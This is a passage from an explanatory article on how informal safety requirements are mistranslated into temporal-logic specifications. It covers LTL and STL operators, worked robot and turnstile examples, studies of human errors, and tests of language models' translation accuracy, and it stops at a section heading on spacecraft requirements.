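# Errors in translating informal safety requirements into formal specifications for agents

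## What is a formal specification, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A formal specification is a statement in a mathematical language, usually a logical formula, that divides a system's possible behaviours into allowed and forbidden ones. Engineers write specifications for robots, flight controls and other software because a computer can then check, and sometimes prove, that a design stays within the allowed behaviours. What people want from the system, the *requirement*, starts out in ordinary language, such as "the robot must not hit anyone". The person who translates the requirement into a formula can make a mistake, and proving that the robot satisfies the formula does not correct it.

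Software engineers have long separated two kinds of checking, verification and validation, for this reason. In 1984 Barry Boehm, quoted in *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, summed up verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" Pezzè and Young (2008) make the distinction more exact in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*. Verification compares two descriptions, such as a program and its specification, while validation compares a description with people's actual needs, which takes human judgment. They call a system dependable if it is consistent with its specification and useful if it meets its actual goals, so a system can easily be dependable in this sense and still do harm.

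Some faults in a specification can be found without knowing what its authors intended. For example, a specification that requires two contradictory properties is wrong on any reading. A translation error is a difference between the behaviours a specification allows and those its authors meant to allow. Most translation errors can't be found by examining the specification alone, because the formula is well formed and consistent.

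### Allowed traces and intended traces

A *trace* records one run of a system as a sequence of states. For a robot, each state might hold its position, its speed and whether anyone is nearby. *Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (2014) defines the meaning of a temporal formula as the set of all sequences for which the formula is true. Call this set A, for allowed, and let I be the set of traces that the specification's writers intended to allow. The specification is *too weak* if A contains a trace outside I, because it then allows behaviour that its writers meant to forbid. It is *too strong* if I contains a trace outside A, because it then forbids behaviour that they meant to allow. A formula can have both faults at once.

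Many papers use "sound" and "complete" for this kind of comparison. Pezzè and Young caution that software engineering writers have not used "sound" consistently, so the plainer pair of terms is less likely to be misunderstood.

People tend to notice when a specification is too strong, because good designs fail or alarms go off during harmless runs. When it is too weak, a design that does the forbidden thing passes its check and nobody notices. Neither fault is easy to measure, because A is exact but I is not, and nobody has written I down. The people behind the requirement may never have thought about some of the traces, and they may disagree about others.

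### Temporal logic in short traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs, adds time to ordinary logic. Its formulas combine propositions, which are basic true-or-false statements such as "the door is open", using the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then) and a few temporal operators. Each trace in the table below lists what is true at moments 0, 1 and 2, and the last entry repeats forever. A dash means that neither p nor q is true.

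| Operator | Meaning | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | p is true always, from now on | p, p, p | p, –, p |
| F p | p is true eventually, now or later | –, –, p | –, –, – |
| X p | p is true at the next moment | –, p, – | p, –, – |
| p U q | p stays true until q is true, and q does come true | p, p, q | p, p, p |
| p W q | p stays true until q is true, or forever if q never comes | p, p, p | p, –, q |

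A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at moment 0. Everything about later moments has to come in through an operator.

The two versions of "until" differ only on traces in which q never becomes true. *LeanLTL* (2025) defines the strong version, p U q, to mean that p is true at least until q is, and that q must eventually be true. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) gives the weak version, p W q, as equivalent to (p U q) ∨ G p. English uses the same word for both. If a pupil is told to stay seated until the bell rings, and the bell is broken, a pupil who stays seated has not disobeyed, but the run violates the strong version.

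This reflects the distinction between *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, and *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A finite part of a trace can show that a system has violated a safety property, but not a pure liveness property, since the good thing may still happen later. The strong until (U) combines the two, so a writer who uses it also requires that something eventually happen, perhaps without noticing.

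Standard LTL is also defined over infinite traces, but every log file ends. Versions of LTL for finite traces therefore need a rule for the last step. *LeanLTL* describes two "next" operators, a strong one that is false at the end of the trace and a weak one that is true there. Anyone who translates the English word "next" into a formula for checking logs has to choose between them.

Propositions that are simply true or false suit software better than they suit machines that move. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces them with inequalities over measured quantities and attaches time limits to the operators. The formula G[0,10](d > 2), for example, requires the distance d to stay above 2 metres for the next 10 seconds. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a tool that checks such formulas on robots and aircraft models, and they set out how STL gives a run a number as well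 as a verdict. The number, called *robustness*, builds up from the smallest parts of the formula:

- for an inequality f > c, it is f − c;
- negation flips the sign;
- "or" takes the larger of two values;
- F takes the largest value in its time window, and G the smallest.

If a robot's distance readings over the window are 2.6, 2.3, 2.1 and 2.4 metres, the robustness of "always d > 2" is 0.1, the margin at the closest approach. If the third reading were 1.7, the robustness would be −0.3. *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) counts a run that scores exactly zero as satisfying the formula, while *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) counts it as inconclusive.

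Robustness can be falsely reassuring because it measures the distance to the edge of A, which may not match the edge of I. If the safe distance is really 3 metres, a robot whose closest approach is 2.8 metres scores +0.8 against the 2-metre formula but is still too close.

Two of the main ways engineers use formulas are *model checking* and *controller synthesis*. In model checking, a program takes a model of the system, usually a finite-state machine, and searches for a run that violates the formula. The standard method builds a second machine that accepts exactly the violating traces and checks whether the two machines share a trace. The engineer receives any shared trace as a counterexample. If there is none, every run of the model satisfies the formula. In controller synthesis, engineers start without a finished design, and software builds a controller directly from the formula. If a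 suitable controller exists, all its runs satisfy the formula whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions.

*Runtime monitoring* evaluates only the run in progress, not all possible runs. A monitor has only a partial trace, so it may not yet have enough data to decide, a problem that Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) address in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*. One remedy in *RTAMT* is to delay the verdict, so that a formula about the next five seconds gets its verdict five seconds late. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried their monitors on a simulated Toyota service robot whose path planner they had deliberately broken. The robot hit a desk, and the formula for the planner failed before the formula for the whole system did, which pointed to the faulty part.

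None of these methods detects a translation error. If the formula is too weak, the model checker accepts a bad design, synthesis may produce a controller that does what the formula should have forbidden, and the monitor raises no alarm.

### A robot in an aisle

A warehouse robot might have the requirement "if a person is in the aisle, the robot must stay stopped until the aisle is clear". We can write p for "a person is in the aisle" and s for "the robot is stopped".

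A hurried writer might put down p → s. This formula is too weak because, without a temporal operator, it applies only to moment 0. Any run that begins with an empty aisle satisfies it, even if someone walks in at moment 1 and the robot drives on towards them.

Adding G and carrying "until" over from the English gives G(p → (s U ¬p)). Now the robot has to be stopped whenever a person is present, as the author intended. But U also requires ¬p to come true eventually. If the person sits down in the aisle and never leaves, the run violates the formula even if the robot stands still forever. The formula is equivalent to G(p → s) ∧ G F ¬p, which means that the robot is stopped whenever someone is there and that the aisle is clear infinitely often. The formula is too strong because G F ¬p constrains the people in the warehouse, whom the robot cannot control.

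The formula G(p → s) matches what the author meant. It doesn't need "until" because G applies the condition at every moment, so the robot stays stopped for as long as p is true. Writers who want to stay close to the wording of the English sentence can use the weak until operator, W, because G(p → (s W ¬p)) allows exactly the same traces.

| Run | p → s | G(p → (s U ¬p)) | G(p → s) |
|---|---|---|---|
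| The aisle is empty; a person enters; the robot keeps moving; the person leaves for good | allows | forbids | forbids |
| The aisle is empty; a person enters; the robot stops for good; the person never leaves | allows | forbids | allows |
| The aisle is empty; a person enters; the robot stops; the person leaves for good; the robot moves on | allows | allows | allows |

The formula p → s gives a different result from the other two on the run in which the robot drives on, and the strong until does so on the run in which the person never leaves. All three agree on the ordinary run in the last row, in which a person comes and goes and the robot waits, so an engineer who tried only that case would see no difference between them.

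The most literal transcription of the English sentence, p → (s U ¬p), has both faults. It allows the robot to drive at anyone who arrives after moment 0. It also forbids any run in which a person is in the aisle from the start and never leaves, even if the robot never moves. How often people write such formulas is an empirical question, but even someone careful about safety can make these mistakes, because they come from reading a formula as though it were English.

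A robot that never moves satisfies G(p → s), and so, vacuously, does any run in which nobody enters the aisle. Neither case is a translation error, because the requirement covered only what the robot does near people. The robot's task needs its own formula, and the two formulas are *realizable* together only if some controller can satisfy both.

### Four places where an error can enter

The errors in the aisle formulas arose when the words were translated into formulas. Errors can also arise earlier, when people put the purpose into words, or later, when a sensor is used to determine whether a proposition is true. Unexamined assumptions about the machine's environment can cause errors too.

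In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) use a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo entrance to show the gap between a requirement's purpose and its wording. The requirement might concern the turnstile, letting visitors in and keeping others out, or the zoo's profitability. If it concerns profitability, the developers might properly advise free entry or selling the land. The wording can also demand too much. Read strictly, "Anyone who has paid should be allowed to enter" is a requirement that no turnstile can meet, because a queue or a police cordon may stand in the way. Jackson and Zave narrow this to the requirement that the machine itself will not prevent another entry.

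The warehouse sentence has a similar gap. Its purpose is presumably to prevent injuries, but it mentions only people in the aisle, so it doesn't cover someone standing just beyond the end, where the robot comes out. G(p → s) is therefore a perfect translation of the sentence but too weak for the purpose. Knowing where people stand in warehouses helps to find this error, while skill in logic does not. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study of research, describes the validation of requirements as highly dependent on such domain knowledge.

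*Grounding* a proposition means tying it to what determines whether it is true. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) shows this step in its simplest form, where a function of the measured signal returns true or false at each instant and the proposition takes that value. If p comes from a camera that misses a crouching worker, then p is false, G(p → s) is true, and the robot moves. If s comes from the wheel speed, the robot counts as stopped while its arm swings. If p becomes true only once the person is in front of the robot, no brakes can stop it in time. Comparing A with I trace by trace will not expose these errors if the traces contain only p and s, because the errors lie in what p and s stand for.

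In *RTAMT*, Yamaguchi and colleagues wrote a service robot's collision formula over the true positions of the robot and the objects around it, with a minimum distance of 0.3 metres over a window of 3 seconds. A simulator supplies true positions, but a robot in a real building has only its own estimates. If its estimates of its own position and a person's are each off by 7.5 centimetres, away from each other, a true distance of 0.25 metres, which violates the formula, appears as 0.4 metres, which satisfies it. A separate formula for perception requires the error to drop below 0.1 metres at least once in any 5 seconds, which allows larger errors throughout a 3-second collision window. The robot can also pass too close to an object between measurements without violating the formula, because in the discrete-time version of STL the formula applies only at the instants of measurement.

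What people assume about the environment matters just as much, and Jackson and Zave's scheme shows where it enters. They distinguish the requirement R, which describes how people would like the world to be, from the domain knowledge E, which describes how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The specification S describes what the machine does at its boundary with the world. Their S is narrower than a formal specification in general: it may mention only events that the machine shares with the world, may constrain only those that the machine controls, and may not depend on the future. The job is done when domain knowledge and specification together imply the requirement:

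E, S ⊢ R

At the zoo, R includes the rule that entries never exceed payments. The machine can't detect entries or force anyone to pay, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Domain knowledge connects these abilities to the rule. Each entry follows a push, and no new push can happen before the previous visitor is through, so entries never exceed pushes. The machine therefore only needs to keep pushes from exceeding payments. Nobody can push a locked barrier, so it does this by locking the barrier after a push uses up the last coin. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push, so S requires the machine to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the push.

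Suppose the damper wears out and the guaranteed gap between pushes shrinks to half a second. A machine that locks after 700 milliseconds still meets S, and E and S still imply R, but visitors get in without paying because E is now false. Neither the program nor a proof about it contains any information about the damper's condition. Looking back on this line of work, Zave wrote that the environment is "the only thing" for requirements, not just the most important one.

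Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes the same failure in a car, where it is more serious. An automatic handbrake should release when the driver wants to set off. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so its specification is to release the brake when the engine speed rises. The argument that this is enough assumes that the sensor registers a rise exactly when the engine speeds up, that the engine speeds up exactly when someone presses the accelerator, and that someone presses the accelerator exactly when the driver wants to go. But when the air conditioning switches on, the engine can speed up and release the brake even though the driver wants to stay put. The rule could exclude increases caused by the air conditioning, or the driver could be given a button to release the brake. Van Lamsweerde also requires all the statements in such an argument to be consistent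 with one another. This condition is easy to forget but necessary, because contradictory assumptions imply any requirement.

His aviation example, taken from Jackson, is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day and had a serious incident. He writes that the incident may have resulted from an assumption implicit in the braking logic, that the wheels are turning if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. This assumption fails when a plane aquaplanes, because the plane moves while its wheels do not turn.

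## What mistakes do people make when they write and check temporal logic?

Errors in turning a sentence into a formula are easier to count than wrong assumptions like the one about an aircraft's wheels on a wet runway, because a researcher can settle on the correct formula in advance and compare it with what people write. In 2022, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues published *Little Tricky Logic*, which they describe as the first study of misconceptions about LTL. They began it after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing the logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed the mistake, although some of the audience knew LTL.

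### Writing and reading LTL

In spring 2020, 90 students on a logic course at a US university wrote questions and answered one another's, which gave the researchers a list of suspected errors. The researchers turned the most revealing questions into a test and gave it to three more groups: 57 students on the same course in 2021, 29 researchers with some LTL experience, and 11 students in 2022 who explained their reasoning aloud. People translated English sentences into LTL, translated LTL formulas into English, and decided whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Most questions concerned a panel of red, green and blue lights. In the English-to-LTL task, any formula equivalent to the expected one counted as correct.

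| Group | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

People made errors about twice as often when writing formulas, the task that produces specifications, as when reading them. Some of the gap may be because the two tasks used different questions. Reading questions were also easier to answer correctly without understanding the formula. For example, someone can acceptably translate r U g as "red is on until green is on" without showing what they think "until" means. The trace questions were partly meant to detect this.

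The sample is narrow. All the students took one course with one instructor, and each researcher answered only two writing questions, so the 28% comes from 58 answers. Nobody was working on a real system or had a tool that could check a formula's meaning. A tool would not necessarily have helped, because a model checker finds no counterexample if the design has the same fault as the formula. On the other hand, each requirement was a single short sentence, and those that confused people in 2021 had been reworded, whereas requirements at work are usually longer and less carefully edited.

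### The main types of error

The most common writing error was leaving out "always" (G). In one question, the requirement was that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next moment and on again at the moment after that. With r for "the red light is on", the correct formula is G(r → (X ¬r ∧ X X r)). Without the G, the formula applies only to moment 0, like p → s in the warehouse aisle. On the trace –, r, r, where the red light comes on at moment 1 and stays on, the formula without G is true because the light is off at moment 0, but the correct formula is false. Greenman and colleagues found a missing "always" in 47 answers from the 2021 students, about a third of that group's wrong formulas, and in 7 from the researchers and 10 from the 2022 students. Every writing question had at least one such answer in every group.

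Confusion about "until" showed up mainly when people read formulas or judged traces. About half of the 2021 students, nine of the eleven in 2022, and two of the researchers treated U as the weak until, W. This mistake would make r U b true on a trace where red stays on forever and blue never comes on.

Other people thought that r U b requires red to go off when blue comes on. But the formula is true on a trace where red is on throughout and blue comes on at moment 1. In English, "until" only sometimes implies that the first condition ends. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences about a robot. If the robot's motor is on until it reaches the destination, we expect the motor to stop there. If the robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, it may still stay in the dock afterwards. Someone who translates the first sentence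 as "on U destination" has allowed the motor to keep running after the robot arrives.

People also attach constraints to the wrong moment. One researcher, asked to write that red is on in exactly one state, wrote ¬r U (r ∧ G ¬r). Because G includes the present moment, r ∧ G ¬r requires red to be on and off at once, so no trace satisfies the formula. The correct formula is ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r), with an X before the G. An engineer would soon notice this mistake because every design would fail the check.

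The same kind of error can make a formula too weak, which is harder to notice. Suppose a robot must stay docked (d) until it is charged (c) and must then send a report (m). The formula d U (c ∧ F m) captures this. If the writer puts F m outside the "until", the result is (d U c) ∧ F m, which allows the report to come before the robot is charged. A robot that reports at moment 0, finishes charging at moment 1 and never reports again satisfies the second formula but not the first.

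Other errors come from assuming that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Lights and doors usually behave that way, but a proposition in LTL can change at every moment unless the formula prevents it. One sentence in the test described a red light that is on for zero or more moments and then goes off for good, which is r U G ¬r. The wrong formula r ∧ F G ¬r requires red to be on now and eventually off for good, but it doesn't keep red on in between. The trace r, –, r, –, where the light flickers, satisfies it. The formula is also too strong, because it forbids a trace in which red is never on, which "zero or more" allows.

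In four answers, the researchers made a related assumption, that F refers to the first moment when something happens. For "exactly one state", they wrote formulas such as F(r ∧ X G ¬r). The flickering trace satisfies this formula too, because the part inside F is true at the trace's last red moment, whatever came before. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper and in talks.

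Specialists in these errors can make them too. *Little Tricky Logic* describes one common wrong answer, (G r) U ¬r, as unsatisfiable. By the paper's own definition of U, the formula is equivalent to ¬r. Any trace in which red is off at moment 0 satisfies it, because there is no earlier moment at which G r must be true.

Many of the errors may come more from ordinary English than from the logic. Gordon's *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* reanalyses the formulas that the 29 researchers and the 11 students wrote. A sentence such as "The door will open when you approach" can describe one occasion or a standing rule, and a writer who takes it as one occasion leaves out G. English speakers also hear "and" as "and then" when a sentence tells a story, but ∧ doesn't specify order. Gordon found that explanations of this kind fit 12 of the researchers' 15 wrong formulas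 and 12 of the students' 25. One person classified the errors, and a plausible explanation for an error doesn't prove its cause, so some of these may be slips. If Gordon is right, teaching people the operators more thoroughly will not be enough, because they also need to notice what an English sentence implies without stating.

### Formulas for traces that end

People make further errors when they write formulas for checking logs, because a log has a last state. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues studied this finite-trace version of the logic in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024). At a UK university, a class of 22 students got 21% of their written formulas wrong, and a class of 18 got 25% wrong. A group of 24 people reached through a research symposium on finite-trace logics got 34% wrong.

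The students and the experts took the test under different conditions, so their results do not show that the students knew more. The students had just attended a lecture on the subject and did the test as homework. The experts received no explanation of the logic and had 15 minutes set aside at a symposium, though many finished later. Only eleven of them said they knew the finite-trace version in particular.

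Some formulas mean something different over finite traces than over infinite ones. Over infinite traces, G(r → X(¬r ∧ X r)) makes red alternate off and on forever once it has come on. Over finite traces with the strong "next", each red state requires another two steps later. A finite log must eventually fail that requirement if red ever comes on, so the formula is satisfied only by logs in which red never does. Seven answers were wrong about this, including one in which the formula was read as requiring a trace of at least three states. A monitor using the formula would report a violation for every log in which the light came on. In four answers, ¬X b was misread in the opposite way, as meaning that a second state exists and is not blue. A log with only one state also satisfies it.

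The mistaken formula F(r ∧ X G ¬r) for "exactly once" appeared again in 24 answers from 14 people, and eight of those answers came from the symposium group. The 2024 study also tested beginners, students on an embedded systems course in the US, who got about two thirds of their formulas wrong. Some thought a string of X operators covered a whole stretch of time. To say that red can't stay on for three states in a row, they wrote G(¬X X X r). That formula forbids red from moment 3 onward but still allows three red states in a row at moments 0, 1 and 2.

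### Checking someone else's specification

An engineer may also have to check whether a formula written by a colleague, or learned from data by software, matches the intended requirement. Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested how well people do this with STL.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) recruited 62 adults from the general public and formal methods research groups. Each judged 30 specifications for the blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue wins by reaching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved in this experiment. Participants chose one of three answers for each specification: every plan that satisfies it wins, some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it. To choose between the first two, they had to decide whether the specification was too weak to guarantee a win.

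Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would score about 33%, but approving every specification without reading it would score about 50%, because half were valid. People's errors also leaned toward approval, as they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan. They found a similar pattern in the trace questions from *Little Tricky Logic*, where people had more trouble with traces that violated the formula.

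Scores rose with familiarity with formal methods, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28. The 13 participants who knew the field were very confident, and about equally so when they were right and when they were wrong. People did not do detectably better with a specification in indented English or a decision tree than with the raw formula, although they preferred the English. Researchers often claim that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that did so, none of which had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

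In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples makes people more careful. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a game in which the blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red one. A control group only gave answers. The other participants had to draw runs that satisfied the specification. They needed three winning runs before approving it, or one losing run before rejecting it. For roughly half of these participants, software checked whether each run satisfied the specification.

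Accuracy was 62% in the control group, 66% among people who drew runs without feedback and 67% among those who drew them with feedback. The differences were not significant, and overall accuracy was 65%. Participants had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would give 50%. The higher score than in the 2023 experiment is therefore not evidence that people had improved at the task.

Drawing runs roughly doubled the time people spent but did not make them more accurate, and the runs they drew suggest why. Without feedback, about a third of the runs violated the specification they were supposed to satisfy. People who wrongly approved a bad specification had often drawn runs that did satisfy it. They understood the formula well enough to find three good runs, but this did not show that the formula excluded bad ones. One participant described a more thorough method, imagining that the robot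 was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

Both experiments are limited as evidence about professional reviewers. Most participants were new to the task, and approving a specification that let a robot crash cost them only a small bonus. Real checking is probably harder, because the games had an exact rule for winning and real intentions are vaguer. The bias towards approving may depend on the set-up, because in the second experiment accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, which left about 15 in each group. They could have missed a modest benefit from drawing runs, or one that takes more than one session to appear.

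### Patterns, structured English and tutoring

One remedy is to use ready-made patterns instead of writing formulas from scratch. In 1999, Dwyer and colleagues published a catalogue of patterns that recur in specifications from industry and research. Menghi and colleagues later compiled one for robot missions from hundreds of requirements in ordinary language. A typical pattern is G(p → F q), which means "whenever p happens, q eventually follows". The G is part of the template, so the writer can't forget it. Greenman and colleagues suggest that a robotic pattern for visiting places in a strict order would suit people who expect F to pick out the first occurrence. They also point out that such catalogues describe normal use, not misunderstandings. A catalogue is therefore good evidence of which forms people need, but not of how often its users would choose the wrong one.

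Structured English goes further and hides the formula from the writer. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes the restricted language used in NASA's requirements tool FRET. The writer fills in up to six fields: when the requirement applies, what triggers it, which component it concerns, the word "shall", how soon the response must come, and what the response is. The tool then translates the result into temporal logic by fixed rules.

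FRET makes the choice between possible meanings explicit, which is an advantage over plain English, but the writer still has to choose the right words. A condition with "upon" triggers the response when the condition first becomes true, while "whenever" triggers it every time the condition is true. Mendoza and colleagues discuss an aircraft requirement that begins "Exceeding sensor limits", which could mean either. Suppose the aircraft must pull up at the moment after each trigger, the sensor limit is exceeded from moment 1 onwards, and the aircraft pulls up only at moment 2. This run satisfies the "upon" version and violates the "whenever" version. The experiments by Mendoza and colleagues concern language models that write FRET's language, so they don't give an error rate for people.

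Operators named with English words can cause errors. The 2021 students in *Little Tricky Logic* used a language called Electrum, in which the operator X is written "after". Some wrote "Red after (not Red)", as they might in English, to mean that red goes off after being on. Electrum treated the space before "after" as an unwritten "and", so it accepted the formula with a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues reported this to the board of Alloy, the language that Electrum extends, and the board agreed to make such formulas errors. The course renamed the operator "next_state", which seems to have helped, based on the researchers' data.

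Tutoring tools are designed to correct these misunderstandings directly. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the LTL Tutor, which asks multiple-choice questions whose wrong options each match a known misconception. The software creates these options by altering the correct formula, for instance by deleting a G. A learner who chooses a wrong option sees a trace that satisfies one of the two formulas but not the other. After five wrong answers, the tutor explains the learner's most likely misconception.

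By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The most common error again involved "always" and made up 29% of wrong answers. The overall error rate can't be compared with the 47% in the writing tests, because these users chose an answer instead of writing a formula. It also doesn't show that the tutor works. In their 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues modelled how the chance of a correct answer changes as learners answer more questions, allowing for the difficulty of the formulas. Without a comparison group, such a model can't separate the tutor's effect from the effects of practice or the course the learners are taking.

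The most encouraging results come from PICK, a tool that lets people choose between formulas without reading them. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of the tool. PICK starts with several candidate formulas, which may come from a language model, and finds traces on which they disagree. A person accepts or rejects each trace, and a candidate normally drops out after two votes against it. In the LTL study, participants with almost no knowledge of the logic did as well as people with training. They judged a median of 13 traces when there were nine candidates and 8 when there were three.

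The best controlled evidence concerns regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. Prasad, Austen and colleagues gave four problems to groups of 50 people. Those who picked from a list of candidates were right 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the problem. Those who judged examples without seeing the list were right 58% to 84% of the time, and the difference was significant on three of the four problems.

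Examples helped here but not in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, perhaps because they were chosen differently. People who draw their own runs tend to draw ordinary ones, while PICK searches for unusual cases that separate one formula from another, such as the person who never leaves the warehouse aisle. The evidence for PICK is weaker for LTL than for regular expressions, because the LTL study compared its participants with people in earlier studies, not with a randomly assigned group. If all the candidate formulas PICK starts with contain the same error, the traces on which they disagree won't reveal it.

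## How accurately do language models translate requirements into formulas?

PICK's usefulness therefore depends partly on how accurately language models write its candidate formulas. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models correctly translated anywhere from about a quarter of the requirements to nearly all of them. The lowest scores come from older models and the highest from short sentences with only one plausible meaning, so neither is a good estimate of accuracy on a real requirements document.

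The first programs used hand-written rules to parse each sentence with a grammar or match it to a fixed pattern, so they worked only for the kinds of sentences researchers had planned for. The next systems learned from pairs of sentences and formulas. According to *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025), these often did poorly on real requirements unlike their training examples. Two systems from 2023 use large language models. nl2spec has a model translate a requirement piece by piece, so that a user can correct one piece without rewriting the whole formula. Lang2LTL uses a model to find the phrases that refer to particular things, then matches each phrase to the most similar entry in a database.

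### The steps of a translation

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into steps that can be tested separately. Given the requirement "whenever someone is in aisle 4, the robot must be stopped", the translator first finds the phrases that will become propositions and replaces them with placeholders, giving "whenever A, B". It then chooses and nests the operators to get G(A → B). It also has to ground the placeholders in the system's own vocabulary, for example by replacing A with occupied(aisle_4) and B with stopped(robot).

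Each step can go wrong independently. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that turned the whole of "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute" into a single proposition. A formula built on that proposition can't refer to the flute separately from the team. A mistake in the operators changes what the formula requires or when it applies, and a mistake in grounding can produce a well-formed rule about the wrong aisle. High published scores usually cover only the operators, because researchers test the translation with placeholders and don't check what the placeholders stand for.

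### Comparing a formula with a reference

Researchers score a language model by comparing its formula with a reference formula written by a person. Formulas that look different may allow the same traces, as ¬(a ∧ b) and ¬a ∨ ¬b do, so Danso and colleagues used a model checker to compare meanings instead of text. One formula *entails* another if every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The checker tests this by searching for a trace that satisfies the first but violates the second. Two formulas are equivalent if each entails the other.

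When the formulas are not equivalent, the two checks also show the kind of error. Suppose the reference for the warehouse robot is G(p → s), where p means that a person is in the aisle and s that the robot is stopped. If a model writes p → s, the reference entails the model's formula but not the reverse, so the formula is too weak. If it writes G(p → (s U ¬p)), the model's formula entails the reference but not the reverse, so the formula is too strong. If it writes p → (s U ¬p), neither formula entails the other, and the model's formula has both faults.

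Danso and colleagues ran these checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, using 56 sentences from their main test. They told the model which propositions to use but gave it no worked examples. They could compare 54 of its formulas with the reference. The counts below correspond to the percentages they reported.

| Does the reference entail the model's formula? | Does the model's formula entail the reference? | Result | Formulas |
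|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equivalent | 25 |
| Yes | No | Too weak | 14 |
| No | Yes | Too strong | 4 |
| No | No | Too weak and too strong | 11 |

All 54 formulas are valid LTL, so a syntax check would accept them all, including the 29 that are wrong. Of those 29, 25 allow something that the reference forbids. The errors were more evenly split when the prompt included three worked examples, with 9 formulas only too weak, 7 only too strong and 8 both. The sample is small, but a tendency towards weak formulas would be worrying because they are harder to notice. The main experiment in the same paper also showed a slight tendency towards weak formulas. Danso and colleagues call this "over-specification", but by their own definitions it is under-specification.

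### Seven older models and three kinds of prompt

That main experiment covered seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models received English sentences and a list of propositions to use. Of the 447 sentences, 306 derive from *Little Tricky Logic*, the study of human errors, and the rest come mainly from textbooks.

The prompts came in three formats. A brief one listed the operators, and a detailed one added a grammar and definitions. The third presented the task as Python code to complete, with each formula written as a nested expression of parts such as Always and Until. It also included a working program that checks whether a trace satisfies a formula.

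Danso and colleagues report in their main text that, on average, only 24% of the models' formulas were equivalent to the reference, but this figure understates what the better models could do. It also conflicts with the appendix, which gives averages of 46% for the Python format and 32% for each of the other two, so the overall average cannot be as low as 24%. The way unusable outputs were counted probably explains some of the confusion. More than half of the recorded outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash could not be compared with the reference because they were malformed or used the wrong propositions. Danso and colleagues write that they excluded such outputs, but the scores for these two models are close to what they would be if those outputs were counted as wrong. Excluding them raises Claude's best score in the detailed results from 33% to 65%, which is similar to the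 61% to 64% scored by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had few unusable outputs. The paper's summary also lists a best score of 72%, which does not appear in the detailed results.

The paper presents the gain from Python as its most notable finding, but the averages exaggerate it because different models were given different prompts. No GPT model was given the Python prompt, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash were given only that one. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were given all three prompts. Among usable outputs, Claude was right 43% of the time with the brief prompt, 57% with the detailed one and 63% with Python, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed between 45% and 49% with all three. The detailed prompt is also flawed. It never defines "until", and it forbids past-time operators but then lists them as permitted. Some of Claude's improvement with Python may therefore come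 from having a complete definition of the logic rather than from Python itself.

Models most often put operators in the wrong place or gave them the wrong scope, and some swapped G and F. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the correct formula for only a little over 60% of the sentences, but in a separate task it was right 98% to 100% of the time when judging whether a trace satisfied a formula, with both written in Python. Ignorance of the logic therefore does not fully explain the errors. People also make fewer mistakes when reading formulas than when writing them.

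By late 2026 all seven models were out of date, so these scores do not describe current systems. The scores may also overstate how well the seven models translate, because part of the test material had been public for years and could have been in their training data.

### Requirements from two spacecraft

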